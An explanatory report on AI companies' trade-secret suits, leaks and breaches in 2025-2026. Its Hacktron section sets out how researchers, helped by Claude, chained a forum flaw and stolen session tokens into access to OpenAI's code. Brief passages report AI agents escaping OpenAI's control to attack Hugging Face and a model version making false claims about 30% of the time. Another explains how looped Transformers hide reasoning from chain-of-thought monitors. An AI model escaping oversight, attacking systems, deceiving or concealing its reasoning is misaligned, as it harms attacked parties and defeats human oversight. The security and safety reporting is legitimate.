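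Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars xAI from refiling it, because she thought another attempt would be "futile." xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, did not immediately comment. OpenAI called the suit part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk.

The court therefore found only that xAI had given no adequate reason to think OpenAI had xAI's secrets. It did not decide whether OpenAI had them, and heise's *AI secrets* notes that the court did not need to examine whether the accusations were true.

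### Where hiring becomes theft

Under the two rulings, a company in California can recruit several people from one competitor, pay them very well and ask them about their previous work. If some of them took files, the company is not automatically liable as long as it didn't ask for, receive or use the files. The employees can still be sued individually.

According to Tishler, the result might have been different if a recruiter had told candidates to bring confidential material, if OpenAI had made a job conditional on receiving it, or if xAI had pointed to a sign that stolen information had reached OpenAI's products.

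Lin had accepted evidence of that last kind in July 2025, in the logistics company Flexport's suit against a startup called Freightmate AI. According to OpenAI's summary of the case, the claim went forward because Flexport said that a former employee had kept its secrets and that Freightmate was using them, and because Freightmate had launched a product with functions similar to those in the allegedly stolen source code.

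Evidence of use is harder to find in a dispute over a language model. Users can see what a shipping program does, but they can't tell from a model which training code produced it. If ChatGPT had become much better at reasoning in late 2025, the cause could have been xAI's methods, OpenAI's own research or DeepSeek's published recipe. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* identifies proof of use as a problem xAI would have faced even if it had survived the motion to dismiss.

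A plaintiff must present a plausible case before it can get access to the defendant's systems, even though it needs that access to find out whether it has a case. Tishler notes that courts have not lowered the standard for AI companies to make up for this. She advises plaintiffs to investigate thoroughly before suing and to look for outside signs, such as an unexpected jump in a competitor's abilities or a patent application that only the plaintiff's work could explain.

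The rule will probably let some real misappropriation go unpunished, particularly when it happens in conversation. An interviewer who asks what went wrong with a candidate's last training run may learn a secret without requesting one. But if such questions were enough to justify a suit, xAI's competitors could sue it over nearly any experienced researcher it hired, and companies would have a reason to avoid hiring people with expertise.

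A former employer can still sue the person who took the files, as xAI did with Li. A suit works best when the employee has copied something and left records of it, and does little about an engineer who remembers the main results and puts nothing in writing.

### Apple and OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a different kind of secret, the design of consumer hardware. OpenAI is developing AI devices, and in 2025 it bought io Products, a hardware startup whose founders included Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who had worked on the iPhone and Apple Watch. Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* reports that the suit also names io Products, Tan and Chang Liu, another former Apple employee, and alleges a coordinated scheme. OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations.

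Apple has since broadened its claims and made them more specific. In August it said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level," according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. On December 1, Dent (2026) reported in *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* that Apple now put the number of stolen secrets at 481. According to Qureshi (2026), in *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit*, the amended complaint concerns hardware designs and circuit schematics, and also accuses OpenAI of destroying evidence.

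This gives Apple several advantages over xAI. Apple has sued individuals as well as companies, so part of its case could survive even if the claims against OpenAI failed. It also says people used its information after they moved to OpenAI, whereas Li never worked there and Fraiture had deleted his copy. Proof should also be easier to find, because an engineer can take apart a finished device and compare its circuits with a schematic.

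Apple's list of 481 items helps it show what it believes it lost, but Apple still has to prove that each item was secret and that OpenAI wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. Apple may not be able to prove this for every item. In Ding's case, the jury reportedly found only 15 of 112 alleged secrets proved.

OpenAI has argued that Apple did not protect its secrets well enough. A lawyer consulted for AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) expected this defense to go badly. Ding's lawyers made a similar argument about Google's files. The law requires only reasonable measures, so OpenAI would need to show serious carelessness rather than a few gaps. OpenAI also says that Apple built its case by monitoring Liu's personal messages without permission after he had left.

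OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27. OpenAI says that Apple rehired a former employee who had spent six months at OpenAI and had access to details of a new device and plans for later ones, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI first told the court about this in October, when it said that the employee had taken confidential files and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple denies using the employee to get OpenAI's information.

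OpenAI now has to make an argument much like the one it opposed in the xAI case. It says that "given the timing," the employee may have joined OpenAI to steal the documents, but in 2025 it told Lin that suspicious timing was not enough to show that a new employer had encouraged a theft. OpenAI also says the information reached Apple, whereas xAI never said its source code reached OpenAI. If OpenAI can support this allegation, its claim is stronger than xAI's was, even if Apple did not plan the theft.

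OpenAI also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working on its devices and of trying to intimidate employees who might leave. OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple. If that figure is right, the 13 or so employees Apple had accused by August were about 3% of those who moved.

OpenAI has promised not to use the secrets allegedly taken from Apple, according to a headline in The Straits Times. OpenAI gives up little by promising this if it never had the secrets. The promise gives Apple some protection while the case continues, but it does not settle whether anyone used the secrets earlier.

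## Exposed code and vendor breaches in 2026

xAI and Apple sued over employees who allegedly took files with them. In four other cases between March and July 2026, AI companies lost control of confidential material without a disloyal employee. Anthropic twice published its own by mistake, hackers breached a company that supplies training data to several developers, and three security researchers got into OpenAI's private code.

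### The Mythos draft

In late March, Anthropic left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible through its content system, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. According to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026), Fortune obtained the draft and reported on it a few days before the company's next leak.

The draft called the model both Mythos and Capybara. Anthropic then sold models in three sizes, from smallest to largest: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The draft described Capybara as a new tier above Opus that was larger, more capable and more expensive. It also warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic already considered its best public model, Opus 4.6, dangerous in this respect because it could find unknown software flaws on its own.

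In Nolan's account, the draft contains plans and a risk assessment but no methods. Competitors learned that Anthropic had built a larger model and thought customers would pay more for it. This was mild evidence that increasing model size still brought gains, which the press reports of late 2024 had cast doubt on. But the draft was a launch announcement, written to sell a product, and readers could not check its claims about capability. Anthropic has since confirmed the leaked name by using it publicly, for Claude Mythos 5.2 among others.

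### How Claude Code's source became public

On March 31, thousands of developers began reading the source code of Claude Code, the program that lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on their computer. Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, more than double what it had been at the start of the year, according to VentureBeat (2026).

Every user already had a copy of the program, but in a form that is hard to read. Anthropic's engineers write Claude Code in a language called TypeScript, in about 1,900 files with descriptive names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a tool called a bundler combines the files, removes the comments and shortens the names. A made-up one-line example shows the effect:

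- As written: `function addTax(price) { return price * 1.08 } // 2026 rate, check yearly`
- As shipped: `function a(b){return b*1.08}`

Both versions do the same calculation, but a reader of the shipped one can't tell that it concerns tax or that someone has to check the rate. Errors in the shipped version are also hard to trace, so bundlers can produce a source map, a file that links each position in the shipped code to the matching line of the original. A source map often includes the full text of the original files. Developers who want their code to stay private normally don't share the map, because anyone who has it can restore the readable version.

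Anthropic exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code when it uploaded version 2.1.88 to npm, a public software registry, with a 59.8-megabyte source map included. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, found the file and posted a link to the code on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time. *Inside Claude Code*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website, dates the upload to March 30, while VentureBeat dates it to the morning of March 31. Time zones could explain the difference, since California is three hours behind New York.

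Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. It called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach," said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. According to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that someone had probably taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to catch the file, although the earlier leak had shown the need for a check like that 13 months before.

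Anthropic quickly removed the package from npm and from the code-hosting site GitHub. By then, users had made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*. That many copies would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that the code is still a trade secret. Anthropic can still use copyright to object to copies of the text, but copyright does not cover the ideas, so a competitor can study the design and write its own program.

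### What the code contains

A language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called a harness, selects the text the model receives and carries out the actions specified in its output. The leaked code is Claude Code's harness. It doesn't include Claude's weights or the code that trained them, so it couldn't reveal how many experts Claude has, if any, or how Anthropic scores attempts in reinforcement learning. xAI's alleged loss of its entire code base to a departing engineer would be more serious because that code base would include training code.

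Engineers who read the code found more than 40 tools, for jobs such as reading files and fetching web pages. Each tool has its own module and a permission check between the model and the user's computer. More than 2,500 lines are devoted to checking commands before they run. A controlling agent can split a large job among several subagents, give each its own tools and permissions, and let them coordinate through shared memory.

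The design of the memory attracted the most interest. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and tends to get confused as a long session fills it. Claude Code divides what it remembers into three layers:

1. An index that is always in the context window. Each line is about 150 characters long and only records where to find something.
2. Notes on particular topics, which the model opens when it needs them.
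3. Transcripts of past work, which it can search for a relevant line but never loads in full.

Suppose a project has 100 notes of 1,000 tokens each. Loading all of them would take 100,000 tokens. An index with one line per note is about 15,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens, and opening the two relevant notes adds 2,000, for a total of about 6,000.

To keep its memory accurate, the agent updates the index only after successfully writing the file, so failed attempts don't appear there. It also has instructions to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the actual code before acting.

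When a conversation still grows too long, the harness compresses it in three stages. It first trims stored tool output. As the conversation nears the limit, it has the model write a structured summary of 20,000 tokens. Finally, it compresses the whole conversation, then adds back current plans and recently used files, at up to 5,000 tokens per file.

VentureBeat wrote that competitors could now build similar agents with "a fraction of the R&D budget," and described the leak as a $2.5 billion boost to their collective intelligence. The $2.5 billion is Claude Code's annual revenue, which is a poor measure of the harness's value because customers pay mostly for access to Claude. OpenAI and Google had also already published the code for their command-line coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so anyone could see how a working harness is built without the leak.

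The settings and rules are probably worth more to a competitor than the general design. An engineer could independently think of summarizing a long conversation, but would need to run tests to learn that 20,000 tokens is a good length for the summary. But Anthropic presumably chose its settings to suit Claude, and another model might need different ones.

The code also contains features that Anthropic had not announced. They are switched off in the published build, and a bundler can leave such code out, so the source map may have been the only place an outsider could see them. The largest, Kairos, would keep Claude Code running in the background. While the user is away, a process called autoDream would merge duplicate memories and remove contradictions. VentureBeat counted more than 150 mentions of Kairos, which suggests serious work on it. Other hidden features include a voice interface,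 a subagent that sends demanding tasks to the cloud, and a virtual pet.

One feature, "undercover mode," instructs Claude to keep Anthropic's internal information out of its contributions to public software projects. VentureBeat took this as proof that Anthropic makes such contributions in secret. *Inside Claude Code* suggested more cautiously that the mode could let Anthropic test unannounced models without revealing them. The instructions show only that Anthropic had prepared for this kind of work. The source map exposed some of the code names the mode was meant to protect, including Capybara.

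According to both articles, the files describe Capybara as a variant of Claude 4.6. The draft blog post instead described a new tier above Opus. Both could be true if Anthropic planned the tier as part of the 4.6 generation. The files also mention Numbat, a model still in testing.

A more sensitive detail in the code's comments was that version 8 of Capybara made false claims 29% to 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for version 4. VentureBeat called such figures invaluable to competitors. They would be if a competitor could run the same test, but neither article describes the test, and a 30% rate on unusually hard tasks could be a good result. The figures do show competitors that a later version of a strong model got worse at something its developers were measuring.

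Paz worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers understand how its models are built and deployed. This seems more plausible for deployment than for how the models are built, because the harness reaches the models over a network. Users faced a more direct risk because, VentureBeat warned, attackers who knew exactly how Claude Code handles permissions could design malicious projects to trick it.

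### The breach of Mercor

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026). On April 2, Fortune reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach.

A supplier of this kind has to know a lot about its customers' methods. For example, a developer that wants to use reinforcement learning to make its model better at diagnosing illness might order 2,000 cases from Mercor, each with a list of the points a good answer must contain and how much each point is worth. To fill the order, Mercor would need to know what kind of case the developer wants, how hard it should be and why the developer rejects some of the work. The press never learned such details about OpenAI's o1. The size of the orders would also suggest which skills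 a developer is trying to improve.

Mercor would not need to know the training algorithm, the amount of computing or the proportions in which a developer mixes this data with other data. But it has similar information from several competitors. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists data selection criteria, labeling protocols and training strategies as secrets that may have leaked, and notes that one breach of a shared supplier can expose all its customers. Sharing a secret with a supplier doesn't normally end its legal protection if the supplier has agreed to keep it confidential.

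The attackers reached Mercor through its use of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on a security tool, then published two malicious releases. These collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. The Next Web dates the releases to March 27 and says they were available for about 40 minutes.

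Even that short a time was enough to cause widespread damage. The Next Web reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, which averages about 90,000 downloads every 40 minutes. Many of those would have been automated or of older, safe versions, but Mercor's description of itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected is believable.

Later, the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan wrote that it was not immediately clear how the gang had got it. Researchers at the security company Wiz believe that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so the stolen credentials are a likely route. Mercor did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the gang's claims. The claims about the breach differ widely in how well anyone has established them:

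| Claim | Standing | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attack on LiteLLM affected Mercor | Confirmed | Mercor's spokesperson |
| Someone took workplace messages, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI | Reported | Samples that Lapsus$ posted, as described by TechCrunch |
| The stolen data comes to about four terabytes | Alleged | Lapsus$ |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft | Alleged | A class action against Mercor |
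| The data reveals AI companies' training methods | Reported | Wired, and unconfirmed accounts online |

The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself found that the breach had exposed four terabytes. Citing court filings and the hackers, it broke this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. These add up to about 4.15 terabytes, so the figures are at least consistent. But 939 gigabytes is more than 15,000 times the size of the source map that held all of Claude Code, which was under 60 megabytes. Either the "source code" includes a great deal of other material or Lapsus$ exaggerated.

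If the breakdown is right, nearly three quarters of the data is recordings and identity documents. Their exposure harms the people in them, but they would be of little use in training a model. No item in the breakdown is labeled as customers' methods, but a few pages of scoring instructions would take up almost no space and could be in the database, the code or the workplace messages. The total size is therefore poor evidence of whether any research secrets got out.

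Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, The Next Web reported, citing Wired. Meta made no public statement. A cautious customer would pause work before it knew what had been taken, and would have reason to say nothing either way, though The Next Web thought Meta's silence "speaks volumes." OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects. The Next Web reported in its summary that Anthropic was also investigating, but in the article itself that the company had not commented publicly on its exposure.

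On April 1, a woman in Hawaii filed the class action in federal court in California, accusing Mercor of inadequate security. The complaint concerns contractors' and customers' personal information, so even if it succeeds, it may not establish what happened to the AI companies' secrets. By April 4, Lapsus$ had begun auctioning the data on dark-web forums. A company that bought the data would know it was stolen, and if the data contained trade secrets, buying it would be misappropriation under US law.

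### Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code

Three researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI gained access to OpenAI's private code on GitHub on July 25, 2026, according to their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). They published it on September 13, and the Wall Street Journal covered it a few days later. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the same events in June, which is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the researchers' detailed timeline.

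The researchers started with OpenAI's public help forum, which is hosted by the company Discourse and is separate from the staff forum breached in 2023. They found a flaw in how the forum software processes images and used it to take control of the forum's server, where they could obtain the tokens that keep users logged in. Because of another flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-in system, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT.

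Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, who can connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to services such as GitHub, Slack and email. The researchers could use those connections as if they were the employees, without attacking GitHub or guessing a password.

### How far the researchers got

To prove their access, the researchers used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository. They said they chose this method to avoid learning anything sensitive. The change, which OpenAI did not accept, would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (proof of concept) and links to the researchers' social media accounts to a documentation file.

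The proposal was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers proposed changes and reported issues in a single sequence, so the repository had collected nearly 1.2 million of the two combined.

Three accounts agree that the researchers saw a small part of what they could have opened, but differ on what they read. 张, in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's report, says they read files in the repository through ChatGPT and stopped when they realized they might come across sensitive data. OpenAI said its review of GitHub found only limited reading of code changes and of metadata, which is information about the repositories rather than their contents. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) describes the information as key data on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code.

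The repository they could have opened was valuable. The Journal's sources said it holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets," which help make its models faster and more efficient, but not the models' weights. In a summary, 张 calls the weights OpenAI's real core asset and treats their absence as reassuring, but a competitor with its own chips and researchers might get more from the code than from the weights.

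OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid for the report, which confirms the access. The description of the repository comes from unnamed people and has not been confirmed.

### Was the test authorized?

OpenAI had authorized only part of the researchers' work. Its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who find security flaws and report them under its rules, explicitly excluded testing of the forum that Discourse hosts. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on September 1 and said the award was for the flaw on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse."

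The researchers took control of the forum between 5:00 and 6:00 UTC on July 25 and submitted their report between 8:00 and 10:00. Although OpenAI already had the report, they got into an employee's account and proposed the code change between 13:30 and 15:30, then stopped. They considered these later steps necessary to show how serious the problem was. The steps probably did help, since an outsider being able to read OpenAI's code is more alarming than one being able to take over a help forum.

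OpenAI decided afterward to treat them as researchers rather than intruders, which is not the same as giving permission in advance. Discourse also accepted a report from them and published a security notice on July 28 telling others who run its software how to update it.

### Claude's part in the intrusion

The researchers chose the target and suspected from the start that the forum might lead to other OpenAI services. Claude helped with the technical work, though headlines said that it had hacked OpenAI. On July 23, the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to inspect the forum's image-processing software, and it found that some security fixes were missing. According to 张, they used a special version of the model available to qualified security professionals. Deutscher reports that the model's first attack worked on the researchers' own copy of the forum software but failed against OpenAI's, which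 had an extra protection. Anthropic released Opus 5 the following day, and the new model quickly found a way around that protection.

The whole effort took less than 72 hours. The team had studied Discourse before and had spent months looking for flaws at leading AI companies, so Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, was too modest when he described them as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex. Hacktron sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity about how easily AI can find such flaws.

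Still, the new model seems to have mattered, since the same team had got stuck using the previous one. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of another AI security company, said that until last year only a few thousand experts could find such flaws, and that AI agents are now giving less skilled people the same ability. The researchers warned that a capable group of attackers could steal an AI company's core secrets in a similar way.

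### OpenAI's response

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI also revoked the affected tokens and login sessions, including any the researchers had collected.

The larger changes also stemmed from an incident about two weeks earlier, when AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. After the two incidents, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, according to 张. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said a security audit had found several serious problems, which the company had fixed. In the week of the Journal's report, OpenAI also disclosed earlier security incidents and announced a new disclosure policy. In 2023, it had not told the public or the FBI about the breach of its staff forum.

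On November 2, OpenAI announced a round of security testing with another outside company, Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. Four days later, it announced that it would also work with Hacktron, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reported. Hacktron will examine how securely OpenAI's systems interact with outside services. Its researchers had used this kind of connection to get from a help forum to OpenAI's code.

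## Dismissals at OpenAI for alleged leaking, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. About two months after Hacktron's researchers got into its code, it dismissed three other researchers, who worked on safety, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. In the accusations that have become public, the alleged recipients were mostly outside safety researchers, not competitors. Both disputes are about how much OpenAI's staff may tell outsiders who check whether its models are safe.

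### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024

The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner, the ally in the headline, was on the "superalignment" team, which Sutskever co-led and which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Nearly everything public about the case comes from Aschenbrenner, so what Izmailov allegedly did is still unknown.

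In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at the time. He said that when he asked what was confidential in the rest, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought this was hardly a secret, because the superalignment team had publicly set itself a four-year deadline in July 2023. His reply is fair, although a team's public deadline is not quite the same information as a company's internal planning date.

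Aschenbrenner also said the document was not the whole reason for his dismissal. In his account, relayed by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, he had written an earlier memo criticizing OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The human resources department gave him an official warning for it and, he says, told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done during the board crisis of November 2023. He says OpenAI told him at the end that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

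OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation," and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the early-2023 breach of its staff forum, and informed the board, before he joined. The Times had connected his memo with that breach, but if OpenAI's dates are right, a different incident may have led him to contact the board.

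The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about the document and punished Aschenbrenner more severely because the memo had annoyed its leaders. Notes of the dismissal meeting could confirm or refute his claim about what he was told there, but neither side has published any. Zvi harshly criticized the reported warning, but made his broader criticism conditional on Aschenbrenner's statements being true.

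Later evidence favors Aschenbrenner's view of OpenAI's security. Five people told Reuters that some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Even if he was right about security, he could still have broken a rule about documents.

### What The Information published about Astra

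The 2026 dismissals came four weeks after a leak about a model's design. On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used an innovative technique in Astra, its next model, that would make the model reveal less of its "thinking." The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer. The article cited people familiar with the matter and said the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry, according to a summary by a Chinese technology site, 智东西's *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026).

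In an ordinary Transformer, each token passes through every layer once. In a looped one, it passes through some of the layers several times. Take a made-up model with 60 layers that runs the middle 20 three times:

- Layers stored: 60
- Layer passes for each token: 40 + 3 × 20 = 100

The model gets the depth of a 100-layer network with the parameters of a 60-layer one. Each extra pass still takes computing time, so any savings have to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer reasoning tokens. 智东西 quotes a developer's estimate that a looped model with 10 trillion parameters could match an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion, a saving of about 28%. The developer was an outsider estimating the effect of the technique, not Astra's actual size.

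Safety researchers care about this because they rely on reading the chain of thought. A model that reasons in writing has to put its intermediate results into words, which a person or a monitoring program can check. The results passed from one loop to the next are only lists of numbers. All Transformers do some of this hidden work, but loops allow more of it between written words, so it matters how far a company takes the technique.

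OpenAI has never confirmed the reported design of GPT-4, but it responded within two days to The Information's report on Astra. According to Kahn (2026), *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues criticized The Information for causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looped Transformers to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which amounts to confirming that Astra uses them. The extent is still unknown, though Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

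Google researchers had already described a looped Transformer in 2018, and other teams had published on the subject since. As with mixture of experts in 2023, competitors learned mainly that OpenAI had adopted a published technique for its best model. Some may already have been using it, judging by the title of a follow-up newsletter from The Information, *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*.

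Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless." He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Without the leak, this debate would not have taken place before Astra's release.

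### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni between September 28 and October 1. Published accounts place the dismissals either in September or on October 1, but the later date is confirmed only as the day the news broke. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first that day, and OpenAI had given a statement to other news organizations by early afternoon. The three wrote on October 8 that OpenAI had fired them "last week," which began on Monday, September 28.

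The Journal's first report said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, but did not name them (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The newspaper later added their names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers say they did not give the news of their dismissal to the media.

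OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In another version of the statement, quoted by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI referred to its policies on "accessing and handling" such information. The word "accessing" matters because one of the three says her dismissal was about access to an email account.

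The researchers replied a week later with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also posted individual explanations, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected. The three cases are quite different:

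| Researcher | Work at issue | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI told him orally that it was the way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job"; OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
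| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her it was that she had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| Balesni | Negotiating commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable | He believes it was for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed, worked with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

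If Wang's account is accurate, the reason OpenAI gave her for her dismissal did not involve disclosing information to outsiders, and headlines about three researchers fired for leaking are wrong about at least one of them.

The three also say in the letter that they were not the source for The Information's article and do not know who was. OpenAI had not publicly voiced that suspicion. They argue that they had no reason to leak the design, because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for hard-to-monitor architectures. This argument is only moderately persuasive, since someone worried about such designs might also want the public to hear about them. But OpenAI has produced no public evidence against the denial. The researchers mention another rumor, about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

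On October 9, OpenAI defended the dismissals, saying it had found a "significant breach of trust" (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026) and that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information." It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

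### The phones and the Signal messages

The Journal reported on October 22 that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but told the newspaper that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

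The title of a syndicated copy, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), attributes the dismissals to Signal chats, which OpenAI's public statement does not mention. A weaker source, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), says the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI's statement does not mention model designs either. Greenblatt has denied helping to leak details of Astra's architecture to The Information.

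The missing messages do not help either side much. Someone who wanted to pass on secrets would have a reason to use the setting, but so would anyone who cares about privacy, as many people in AI safety do. OpenAI can reasonably complain that it could not check what its staff had told an outsider about their work, and the researchers have lost messages that might have cleared them. An OpenAI recruiter also used Signal in 2025 to contact the xAI engineer Xuechen Li. But a job offer is a less sensitive subject than an unreleased model, and OpenAI could have different rules for the two.

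### What the public evidence does not settle

No public evidence identifies The Information's source. The article cites people familiar with the matter, and the concern it describes inside OpenAI suggests that a fair number of employees knew about the design. No one has shown that confidential information reached Greenblatt or METR without permission. OpenAI had authorized at least some of METR's access, so the complaint about Korbak could be about the subject, the channel, the timing or something else.

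The two accounts contradict each other most clearly on the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing them "in real time" for the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general policy but had not said how it applied to an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could help settle this without revealing any secrets by publishing the policy in force that summer and saying which clause each researcher broke. But employers have legitimate reasons not to discuss individual staff in public, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it has no proof of a violation.

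Aschenbrenner's defense two years earlier was almost the same as Balesni's. Both say they removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders, and that this was normal at the time. OpenAI could answer that after 2024 its staff should have known not to rely on their own judgment of what is sensitive. The researchers can reasonably reply that OpenAI had since brought in METR and made contact with outsiders part of Korbak's job.

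### Why outside review needs secrets

Recurrent depth illustrates the underlying problem. To judge whether Astra's chain of thought can be trusted, an evaluator must know how much reasoning the model does outside it. That depends on which layers repeat and how many times, and companies keep these details secret. Without them, an outsider can only take Pachocki's word that OpenAI limited the technique enough.

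Balesni's project had a harder version of the problem, because it involved competitors. Suppose several companies wanted to agree that no model would run its loops more than four times. Each would have to reveal something about its design, first to negotiate the limit and then to prove that it was complying with it. A company that already ran its loops eight times would reveal its method and its lead by objecting. An independent evaluator could keep the numbers confidential, but only if every company gave it access.

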